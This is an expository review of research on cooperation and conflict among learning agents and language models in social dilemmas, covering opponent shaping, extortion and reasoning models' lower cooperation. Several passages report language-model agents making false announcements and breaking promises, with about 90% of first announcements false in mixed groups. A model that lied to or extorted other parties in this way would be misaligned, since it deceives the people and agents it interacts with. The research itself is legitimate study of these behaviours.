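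Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. But the prosocial agents did well even when they could not communicate, so most of their advantage came from their values. Exchanging symbols raised their score by only 0.04, and seeing each other's proposals did not raise it at all.

It is also unclear why visible proposals helped the selfish agents. Proposals had a fixed meaning, but they were also binding, because the agents received whatever division they had accepted. The experiment therefore doesn't show that selfish agents can negotiate in a shared language when their messages aren't binding. Cao and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was that the agents couldn't remember earlier games and so couldn't punish a liar later.

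Later work weakened the conclusion about language. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reports that learners trained with standard methods communicated even when their interests partly conflicted, and communicated more when their interests were closer.

### Language models with a one-word channel

Language models already share a language, so they can skip this step. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models from different developers played a stag hunt. Each got 10 points if all four hunted stag. Otherwise the stag hunters got 0 and the hare hunters 3. Each model was instructed that its only objective was to maximise its own score. In one condition, each model could send the group a single word before choosing.

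Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups made up of two pairs of related models and ran a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot. In the table, cooperation means hunting stag in the first two rows and the share of tokens contributed in the last two.

| Game | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
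| Stag hunt, two pairs of related models | 52.2% | 100% |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 1.6 | 48% | 71% |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 4 | 55% | 100% |

The large effect in the stag hunt fits the theory. A model should hunt stag if it estimates more than a 30% chance that all three others will. If the others decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt stag. The word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds, could raise its estimate that high. Aumann's objection doesn't apply here, because hare hunters get 3 whatever the others do and so gain nothing by misleading them.

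In the public goods game, each of the four players received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. For each token contributed, a player got back 1.6/4 = 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while each of the other three gained 0.4. Ignoring later consequences, contributing was against a selfish player's interest, so the game was a social dilemma.

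After each round, though, players could spend tokens to fine each other, and each token spent took 3 from the target. A player gained 12 tokens by keeping all 20, and the others could cancel that gain by spending 4 tokens between them. The threat of fines could therefore make contributing worthwhile. But imposing a fine also costs tokens, so selfish players would have no reason to impose any in the last round.

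Messages raised contributions in this dilemma but lowered the average payoff over ten rounds from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Each player would have kept 200 tokens if nobody had contributed or fined anyone, so talking seems to have produced both more cooperation and more conflict.

With a multiplier of 4, a player gets back 4/4 = 1 token for each token it contributes, and each of the other players also gets one. A selfish player gains nothing by holding back, so this is not a social dilemma, and even slight concern for the others or fear of a fine makes contributing the better choice. The rise from 55% to 100% therefore doesn't show that talk can overcome a temptation to defect. Neither does the rise in contributions from 0% to 100% in a further test with three OpenAI models, which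 also used a multiplier of 4.

The payoffs are less reliable than the contribution rates. If everyone contributed everything for ten rounds with a multiplier of 4, each player would earn 800 tokens before fines, but Madmoun and Lahlou report 480.

### When language models break their word

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine language models would keep their promises in six one-off games. They told each model what it and the other players had supposedly announced, then asked it to choose an action that would maximise its payout. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they would gain at the group's expense.

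This gap suggests that the models gave some weight to the other players. But some games offered only one of these two kinds of opportunity, so differences between the games may explain part of the gap. The models also had not made the promises themselves, and their written reasoning usually showed little or no awareness that they were breaking one.

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. When all five agents used the same model, they broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game.

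Claude never broke a promise in a game where each player earned three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. If everyone promises an effort of 5, a player that expects the others to keep their promises earns 5 by keeping its own and 4 by reducing its effort to 4. A player that makes less effort than the others also gains nothing if they work harder. Promises are therefore as credible here as in Skyrms's stag hunt, although GPT-5.2 still broke 15.3% of its promises.

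In the game closest to the example dilemma, five diners split a restaurant bill. An expensive dish gives a diner 5 more points of enjoyment than a cheap one and adds 6 to the bill, of which that diner pays only 1.2. Each diner therefore gains 3.8 by ordering it, whatever the others do. But each diner gets 2 if everyone orders expensive dishes and 3 if everyone orders cheap ones.

Groups of GPT-5.2 agents nearly always announced that they would order cheap dishes, then ordered expensive ones and got a payoff of 2 each. Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced expensive dishes, then ordered cheap ones and averaged 2.99. The rate of broken promises is therefore a poor measure of conflict.

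A single Llama agent did badly among other models. It tended to order a cheap dish when the others announced cheap dishes, and the others ordered expensive ones anyway. When it spoke first, it averaged 0.02 with four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62, and 0.82 with four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37. When it spoke last, after hearing everyone else, it averaged only −0.10 among Claude agents and 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents.

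When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents dined together, about 90% of their first announcements were false. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing that they would order expensive dishes. The agents' ratings of their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but the conflict did not lessen, and each diner still got 2 instead of 3.

### Why a model might keep an empty promise

Many of the models' promises were empty in theory, yet the models sometimes kept them. Repetition may be one reason, since an agent that breaks its word can lose the trust of players it will meet again. In the restaurant game, groups of Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. An agent can lower its rate of broken announcements by keeping its promises or by announcing only what it wants to do anyway. Shi and colleagues warn that such changes may reflect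 sensitivity to the prompt instead of strategic learning.

Language models may also do what they announce out of habit, because they learn from human writing, in which people often do what they have just said they will do. In the repeated games, each model's input included its own announcement when it chose an action. The experiments don't test this explanation.

Training may also give a model a dislike of breaking its word. Suppose breaking a promise lowers an agent's utility by *k*. In the example dilemma, breaking a promise to cooperate raises the agent's material payoff by 1, so an agent with a *k* above 1 keeps the promise whatever the other player does, even if it does not care about that player.

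Such an agent may still avoid promising to cooperate, or honestly announce that it will defect, as the Claude and GPT-5.2 agents did in the restaurant. A conditional promise works better. Row could promise to cooperate only if Column makes the same promise. If Column refuses, both defect and get 1. If Column accepts and both are honest, both get 2. This is the same result as with a binding contract that takes effect only if both sign, except that the players' honesty replaces outside enforcement. (Competing sellers could use the same kind of promise to keep their prices high, at their customers' expense.)

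But a dishonest Column would also accept, then defect and leave Row with 0. If *h* is the chance that Column is honest, the conditional promise is worth 2*h* to an honest Row, while making no promise is worth 1, so Row should make the promise only if *h* is above one half. Developers could publish how often their models keep promises. But Claude broke between 0% and 61.9% of its announcements, depending on which of the six games it was playing, so a model's good record in one game may not help much in predicting its behavior in another.

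## What do self-interested agents learn to do to each other?

A reinforcement learner can discover the temptation to defect by trial and error, without knowing any game theory. Let *p* be the probability that Row cooperates in the example dilemma and *q* the probability that Column does. Row's average reward *V* is

*V* = 2*pq* + 3(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *p* + 2*q*

and Column's average reward *W* is 1 − *q* + 2*p*. Many learning methods follow the gradient, which means that they change each of the agent's settings slightly in the direction that raises its reward. The slope of *V* in *p* is −1 for every value of *p* and *q*. Row therefore learns to cooperate less whatever Column does, and Column learns the same.

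Suppose both learners start out cooperating with probability 0.9 and lower it by 0.05 at each update. Each update raises a learner's own average reward by 0.05, but the other's update lowers it by 0.10. After 18 updates neither ever cooperates, and each learner's average reward has fallen from 1.9 to 1. An independent learner in effect assumes that the other will stay the same, and every change each learner made would have raised its reward if that had been true.

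Some learners do not settle on defection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses learners that estimate the value of each action and usually choose the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes choose at random. In a single-round game equivalent to the example dilemma, two identical such learners can end up cooperating most of the time if their initial estimates are high enough and they choose at random less than about 29% of the time. While cooperation looks better, they rarely try defecting and are slow to learn its advantage. When defection finally looks better, both defect, their rewards drop, and cooperation soon looks better again. Geng and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, since defection would still give each learner a higher reward.

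### Scarcity and aggression

In a table of payoffs, defecting takes a single move, but in most real disputes an agent has to learn how to defect, which may be harder or easier than learning how to cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces two small video games to study this. It defines a sequential social dilemma as a game played over many steps in which whole ways of behaving, such as being aggressive or peaceful, have the payoffs of a social dilemma.

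In the first game, Gathering, two independent learners collect apples for a reward of 1 each. An apple grows back some time after an agent takes it. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward directly, so it helps an agent only by removing its competitor for the apples. Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and measured aggression by how often they fired.

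Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removed agents stayed out for a long time, and much less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them up, that agent gains nothing by removing the other. The researchers then had agents trained with plentiful apples play against agents trained with scarce ones. Where the resulting average rewards formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent could gain by removing a peaceful rival and risked being removed if it was peaceful itself.

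In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint catch was larger and when a wolf could share in it from further away.

These results favour the view that incentives produce conflict. The learning method was the same throughout, nobody rewarded aggression, and the supply of apples largely determined how much of it there was. But the agents' abilities also mattered. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so extra capacity helps agents learn whichever behaviour is more difficult. The experiment shows that greater ability can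 increase either aggression or cooperation. But the networks were tiny by current standards (the default had two layers of 32 units), so it provides little evidence about which to expect in today's systems.

### When the players meet again

The slope of −1 applies when Column's future behaviour does not depend on what Row does now. If the players meet repeatedly, Column can respond to Row's earlier moves. Let *w* be the chance that another round follows the current one. Suppose Column plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Row's previous move.

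If Row always cooperates, it gets 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *w*). If Row always defects, it gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − *w*) + *w*, which means *w* ≥ 1/2. Row could also defect once and then cooperate again. It would get 3 now and 0 in the next round instead of 2 in both, so always cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≤ 2 + 2*w*, which again means *w* ≥ 1/2.

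The threshold for the probability of another round is the same as for λ, the weight an agent gives to the other player's payoff. A caring Row counts a fraction λ of Column's gain of 2 as its own, while a selfish Row facing tit-for-tat gets 2 back if there is a next round. Two selfish players who expect to meet again with probability above one half can therefore cooperate as well as two players who care about each other.

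The players may also fail to cooperate. If Column always defects, Row's best reply is to always defect too, however large *w* is. Both patterns are equilibria, and there are infinitely many others. Repetition also doesn't sustain cooperation if both players know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so defecting in the round before won't change what happens in it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

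Independent learners tend to end up in the bad equilibrium. To see why, suppose that Row cooperates with probability *a* after Column has defected and with probability *a* + *s* after Column has cooperated. The number *s* measures how strongly Row returns what Column does. Tit-for-tat has *a* = 0 and *s* = 1. To keep things simple, let Column cooperate with probability *q* in every round regardless of the past, and let the game go on so long that only the averages matter. Row then cooperates in a fraction *a* + *sq* of the rounds, and the average rewards are

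*V* = 1 − *a* + (2 − *s*)*q*

*W* = 1 + 2*a* + (2*s* − 1)*q*

The slope of Column's reward in *q* is 2*s* − 1, so Column learns to cooperate if *s* is above 1/2. Row gains from a higher *q*, but an independent Row takes *q* as given, and the slope of its reward in *s* is then −*q*. With *q* fixed, returning Column's cooperation only lowers Row's reward, so Row does it less and less, until *s* falls below 1/2 and Column starts to defect too. Each agent would have a reason to cooperate if both already returned cooperation reliably, but when neither does, neither has a reason to start.

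Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of independent learners on the repeated game, with each agent remembering only the previous round. The paper's payoffs are 3 lower than those in the example dilemma. With the 3 added back, the learners averaged 1.02 per round, barely more than the 1 they would have got from constant defection. The agents weighted a reward one round later by 0.96, which works like a *w* of 0.96, so cooperation would easily have earned more than defection against a partner that returned it.

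### Which cooperative habits survive learning

An equilibrium only requires that no player gains by switching strategy at the start. Learners face a stricter condition, because they keep trying random actions and so reach situations that two perfect players never would. Geng and colleagues call a pattern of behaviour stable under learning if, in every situation the agent can observe, the prescribed action earns strictly more than the alternative over the long run. They worked out what this requires of agents that remember one round, in a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*. In the example dilemma, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1.

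| Strategy | Weight on the next round needed when random choices are rare | In the example dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Any | Always stable |
| Grim trigger | Above *c*/*b* | Stable above 1/2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Above *c*/(*b* − *c*) | Never stable |
| Tit-for-tat | None is enough | Never stable |

Tit-for-tat fails because of how it responds to accidents. Suppose Column defects once by mistake. Under tit-for-tat, Row then retaliates while Column copies Row's earlier cooperation, so they take turns exploiting each other, getting 3 one round and 0 the next. If *w* is above 1/2, Row does better by forgiving Column and getting 2 every round. A learner discovers this and stops retaliating. If *w* is below 1/2, Row does better by never cooperating.

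Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. After a single defection, both players defect once and then cooperate again. In the example dilemma, a defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in the next round, so the punishment is too mild unless the next round counts for more than the present one. The punishment works better when cooperation is worth more. Geng and colleagues simulated a game with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, in which the next round needs a weight of only 1/4 for the punishment to deter defection. They gave it a weight of 0.999, and agents that started out always defecting learned to play win-stay, lose-shift.

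The remaining strategy, grim trigger, cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. It punishes hard enough, but it almost never returns to cooperation after a defection. Suppose each agent picks its move at random 10% of the time, so that an agent that means to cooperate defects in 5% of rounds. Grim trigger is then stable in the example dilemma if *w* is above about 0.585, according to Geng and colleagues' formula. Yet a spell of cooperation lasts only about ten rounds on average, and restarting it requires both agents to cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes about 400 rounds. Both agents would cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds. A strategy can therefore count as cooperative and stable even though the agents that have learned it defect nearly all the time, at least until they stop exploring.

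Cooperation can last under these conditions, but learners may not reach it, because constant defection is always stable too. In the stag hunt simulations, agents that updated their estimates from small samples of play escaped from defection sooner than agents with large samples, because their estimates were noisier.

Geng and colleagues conclude that agents learn to cooperate if they care enough about the future. But Leibo and colleagues had found that in the game Gathering, agents that gave more weight to later rewards turned aggressive more readily. The findings are compatible because patience favours cooperation when the other player will return it, and aggression when attacking brings more reward later. In Gathering, an agent that removes a rival loses some time but gets more apples afterwards.

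### Shaping what the other agent learns

An agent can do better if it takes into account how its own behaviour changes what other agents learn, instead of treating them as fixed. This is called opponent shaping. Suppose two taxi firms retrain their driverless cars every month on the previous month's trips, and the cars keep meeting at a narrow bridge. If one firm's cars let the other's pass only when those cars have been giving way too, the firm may lose some time this month. But in the other firm's data, cars that give way will now be let past more often, so its cars will learn to give way more next month.

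Foerster and colleagues turned this idea into a learning rule called LOLA. Let θ stand for Row's settings and φ for Column's. Row assumes that Column is about to take one ordinary learning step, which changes φ by η times the slope of Column's reward *W*. Row then improves the reward it expects after that step instead of its current reward. For one setting each, the update is

θ ← θ + δ · ∂*V*/∂θ + δη · (∂*V*/∂φ) · (∂²*W*/∂θ∂φ)

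The number δ is the size of Row's step, and δ · ∂*V*/∂θ is the step that an independent learner would take. The rest is the shaping term, in which ∂*V*/∂φ measures how much Row gains if Column's behaviour shifts, ∂²*W*/∂θ∂φ measures how much Row can change the direction in which Column learns, and η is the size of Column's step. The shaping term is large if Row would gain from a change in Column's behaviour and can influence that change.

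In a single round of the example dilemma, Row has no such influence. The slope of Column's reward in *q* is −1 whatever Row does, so ∂²*W*/∂θ∂φ is zero and a LOLA learner defects like any other. Row does have influence in the simplified repeated game. With *s* = 0.5, *q* = 0.6 and η = 0.5, an independent Row has a slope of −0.6 in *s* and so learns to return less cooperation. For a LOLA learner, ∂*V*/∂*q* is 2 − *s* = 1.5 and ∂²*W*/∂*s*∂*q* is 2, so the shaping term adds 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5. The total slope is −0.6 + 1.5 = 0.9, so *s* rises.

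The rule leads to reciprocity rather than unconditional cooperation. When Row cooperates after Column has defected, which *a* measures, Column gets a higher reward but no reason to cooperate more. The shaping term for *a* is therefore zero, and the ordinary slope of −1 lowers *a*. As *a* falls and *s* rises, Row moves towards tit-for-tat.

Foerster and colleagues found this in the full game, where both agents could react to the previous round. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 per round (on the scale of the example dilemma), and the probability that they played tit-for-tat was 81%, compared with 21% for independent learners. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from samples of play, LOLA pairs still averaged 1.83.

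In another test, the researchers paired different learning methods. Second-order LOLA assumes that the other agent is using LOLA. Each number is the average payoff of the agent named on the left.

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA | Partner uses second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72 | 1.96 | 1.86 |

A selfish principal choosing between the two methods on the left does better with LOLA whatever the other principal chooses. By contrast, a selfish principal would replace benevolent agents with selfish ones. Second-order LOLA earned 1.83 against LOLA, less than the 1.96 that plain LOLA earned, so there was also no sign of an arms race. However, Foerster and colleagues tested only methods that improve by small steps, and they warned that an adversary that searched more widely might be able to exploit LOLA.

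LOLA agents also played the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid. An agent earns 1 for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. An agent that leaves such a coin gives up 1 and spares the other a loss of 2, as in the example dilemma. Independent learners took coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

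### What a shaping agent has to assume

The LOLA agents in the Coin Game could read each other's parameters, which rival firms would be unlikely to allow. When the agents had to infer these parameters from each other's behaviour, the share of coins they collected in their own colour fell to about 60%, close to the 50% expected from picking at random. The LOLA update also needs second derivatives, which are harder to estimate from play than first derivatives, and each higher order of LOLA needs derivatives one order higher.

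*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that the rule also takes the other agent's learning rate η as an input, and a wrong guess can matter a great deal. In the simplified game with an independent Column, *a* falls to 0, and the outcome depends on the η that Row assumes.

| η assumed by Row | Row's *s* | Column's *q* | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
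| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If Row thinks Column hardly learns, it sees little point in rewarding Column's cooperation, and most of the possible gain is lost. If Row thinks Column learns quickly, it settles on full tit-for-tat. If Row thinks Column's learning speed is somewhere in between, it returns just enough cooperation to keep Column cooperating and takes the larger share of the gain for itself.

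When two LOLA agents meet, each also wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner that will respond to pressure, when the other is trying to apply pressure of its own. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and notes that LOLA agents can move away from outcomes where ordinary learners would stably settle. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces such failures to agents that press ahead because they expect the other to give way. Its remedy, as *LOQA* (2024) summarises it, combines LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees. COLA instead tries to remove the inconsistency in the agents' assumptions, so that they no longer mistake each other for independent learners.

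*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) divides the later methods into two families. The first, which includes LOLA and the advantage alignment algorithms that Duque and colleagues introduced in 2024, calculates how the other agent's next update will respond. These methods assume a particular learning rule, and that assumption fails if the other agent is shaping too. The second family, which includes the learning-aware method of Meulemans and colleagues (2025), lets an agent play through many of the other's updates and learn by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward over the whole period. These methods don't need a formula for the other agent's learning, but they require some agents to learn fast and others slowly, and someone has to decide which agents do each.

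### From extortion to cooperation

The middle row of the last table shows extortion, where one agent uses the other's willingness to adapt to get more than an equal share. Suppose Row fixes *a* at 0 and *s* at 0.6. Column's payoff then rises with *q* at a slope of 0.2, so an adaptive Column learns to cooperate all the time. Row cooperates in 60% of rounds and gets 2.4, while Column gets 1.2. Column is still better off than under mutual defection. The outcome is unfair but isn't a conflict in the sense used here.

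If two extortioners each return only 60% of the other's cooperation and never cooperate otherwise, cooperation dies out and both get 1. But if they can still learn, each has an incentive to cooperate more, because the other returns enough cooperation to make it worthwhile. When Row raises its *a* from 0 to 0.1, it cooperates in about 16% of rounds, Column returns some of this, and Row's average rises to about 1.03. Column has the same reason to become more forgiving. Once both have reached an *a* of 0.4, they cooperate in every round and get 2 each.

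Weis and colleagues credit Meulemans and colleagues with this explanation of how selfish agents that shape each other come to cooperate, and they found that the process works without any special machinery for shaping. They trained small sequence models, which are networks that choose each move based on everything that has happened in the game so far. Each model played half its games with another learning model and half with simple fixed players, each defined by five randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. The model was not given its partner's type, so to do well it had to infer the type from the partner's moves and adjust within the game, while its internal settings stayed the same. Researchers call this in-context learning.

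Models trained this way learned to cooperate with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both a new method based on predicting the course of the game and a standard method for training independent learners produced this result. Even independent learners can therefore escape mutual defection with the right training partners.

Two variations supported the explanation. The models ended up defecting when the researchers told each model at the start whom it was playing, and also when each model trained only with another learner. In both cases the models did not need to infer their partner's strategy during the game, so they did not become adaptive enough for a partner to influence them.

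To study the process one step at a time, the researchers also trained a model only against the random fixed players, and it learned to find a good response to each within a game. They then froze this model and trained a second one against it, and the second learned to extort the first. When two such extortioners trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, both within games and from one update to the next. The results held on average over ten runs.

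Every game lasted exactly 100 rounds, so two perfectly rational selfish players would have defected throughout. Weis and colleagues considered the games long enough that networks this small would behave as if they had no end. More capable agents might learn to defect near the end, and then earlier and earlier. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to large models that already learn in context, but they tested it only in this one type of game.

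The result also depends on both agents continuing to learn. If a principal can send an agent that has stopped learning, the simplified game gives the principals these payoffs.

| | Column adapts | Column is fixed on extortion |
|---|---|---|
| **Row adapts** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 2.4 |
| **Row is fixed on extortion** | 2.4, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

This is a game of Chicken, like the one between principals whose readable programs each insisted on 2.4. Mutual extortion leads to cooperation only if neither side can commit to its demand before learning starts.

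### More than two agents

Reciprocity gets harder as the number of agents grows, because an exploited agent may not meet the agent that exploited it again. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 independent learners on networks. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours and saw only each opponent's latest move. In randomly wired networks where each pair of agents had more than a 20% chance of being linked, most populations ended in complete mutual defection. Agents cooperated more in sparser networks, where the average chain of links between two agents was longer.

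In another experiment, letting agents choose their partners from the whole population encouraged cooperation, but telling them who their opponent was could undo the benefit. When agents saw only their opponent's identity and latest move, they cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of interactions. Defectors had learned to pick agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents could also see an opponent's last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50%. Weis and colleagues also found that identifying the other player destroyed cooperation, though for a different reason.

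Reputation can replace repeated meetings if enough agents know it. Geng and colleagues considered a population in which an agent that defects gets a bad reputation and the others refuse to cooperate with it. Cooperation with agents in good standing is stable if the weight an agent gives the next round, multiplied by the chance that a partner knows its reputation, is above *c*/*b*. In the example dilemma, if agents give the next round a weight of 0.9, cooperation is stable only if partners know an agent's reputation at least 56% of the time.

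Each agent's behaviour also has less effect in a larger group. Geng and colleagues modelled groups of *k* agents that pay into a shared pot, which the game multiplies by *r*ᴀ in good times and by a smaller *r*ʙ in bad times. Each defector makes bad times more likely, and good times return only when everyone contributes. If the weight on the future, *w*, is large enough, constant cooperation is stable when *k* is below *r*ᴀ + *w*(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ). With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and a *w* close to 1, the limit is about 4.4, so constant cooperation is stable in groups of up to four. In the simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew.

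Opponent shaping helps little at this scale if each agent has to model every other one. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) rule out methods that need access to the other agents' settings. They instead let agents adjust each other's rewards directly. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour answers with its own recent average reward minus the reported one. The agents then change the rewards they learn from. The first agent adds the lowest answer it received, and each neighbour subtracts the answer it gave.

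Suppose a lone defector in the example dilemma reports its reward of 3 to a partner whose average reward has fallen to 0. The partner replies with −3, so the defector learns from a reward of 0 and the partner from a reward of 3. Cooperating then benefits both agents. Because the replies are differences between rewards, the method still works when all rewards are rescaled. Altmann and colleagues found that an earlier method with learned incentives broke down under the same change.

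But the exchange changes only the numbers the agents learn from. Unless money also changes hands, the defector's principal still receives 3, so a selfish principal has a reason to supply an agent that ignores its neighbours' answers.

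## Do language models cooperate in social dilemmas, and does better reasoning help?

Unlike a new reinforcement learner, a language model already has habits from its training when it plays its first game, so researchers can test how it behaves before it has received any payoffs.

Researchers usually describe the game in a short text and ask for a choice. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) told each model that it and a partner each had 100 points. Option A was to give the points to the partner, who would receive double, and option B was to keep them. This is the example dilemma with every payoff multiplied by 100. The text did not name the game or give the model a goal, and it described everything else, including any future interaction, as uncertain.

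Other researchers do give their models a goal. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) told them to "get the highest possible number of points in the long run". A model that defects in a one-round game after such an instruction may only be following it. If it cooperates, it has either misread the game or given weight to something other than its points.

The number of rounds matters as much as the goal. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) told their models that another round would follow with probability 99%. That is far above the one half needed to make cooperating with a tit-for-tat player worthwhile in the example dilemma, so under these instructions cooperation can be a way to collect points. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that defection can again be the best choice when the players know which round is last. Cooperation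 rates from two prisoner's dilemma studies can therefore measure quite different things.

Details that should not matter can also change how much a model cooperates. OpenAI's o1 cooperated somewhat more in a public goods game when Li and Shirado gave the players more points to start with, even though multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change a selfish player's best choice.

### Forgiving models and empty fisheries

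Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. They first checked that the models understood the rules and could read the history of play, and the models answered most kinds of question with 80% to 100% accuracy. The models were at least as cooperative as a typical human player. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, and especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated.

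The opponents in these games cooperated at random, with a fixed probability. A model's moves could not change that probability, so whenever it forgave a defection it lost points that it had been told to collect. The models had to infer this from the record of play, and Llama 3 behaved more as if it had done so than the other two did. Those two may have forgiven because they were inclined to cooperate, or because they failed to detect that forgiving had no effect.

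People cooperate less when they can't expect anything in return. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) cites an experiment in which people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Gao and Raffo tested five small, older models, and most cooperated at high rates in both conditions. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round. The evidence is weak because each model played only one series of 100 rounds per condition, but it is consistent with the suspicion that some of this cooperation was a default that depended little on the situation.

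The early models did worse when they had to manage a common resource. In GovSim (2024), a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language models shared a resource such as a fishery, which would collapse if they took too much. Liu and colleagues report that most groups failed to maintain cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models consistently exhausted the resource despite good intentions. A group that wants to preserve a fishery still has to work out how much it can safely catch, so one would expect better reasoning to help here.

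### Models that reason before they answer

In late 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which they train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Li and Shirado compared four such models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same developers. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which a player decides how much of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. They also played a four-player public goods game, in which the researchers doubled all contributions and split the total evenly, so a player that contributed 100 points got 50 back and each of the others gained 50. Each model played 100 single-round trials of each game.

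| Model | Share given away in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
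| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version gave less in every pair and every game, but the size of the difference varied widely, and Claude hardly changed in the two dilemmas. Without explicit reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma but gave away half its points in the dictator game. An agent that dislikes inequality could do both, because it would share when it alone decided the split and defect when it expected its partner to defect.

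Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of o1 agents cooperated only about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, the GPT-4o agents cooperated less as the game went on and the o1 agents cooperated more, but the overall rate ended below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. A selfish principal looking at such a group would prefer to be represented by o1, even though groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. (The reported earnings, 3,932 points for all-GPT-4o groups and 740 for all-o1 groups, do not fit the rules as described, under which a group's average per player should lie between 1,000 and 2,000.)

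Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar gap in a longer game that allowed punishment. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The researchers multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Members of one group could then spend tokens to reward or fine each other. The agents had no stated goal and could not exchange messages. Exchanging messages had raised contributions in Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game.

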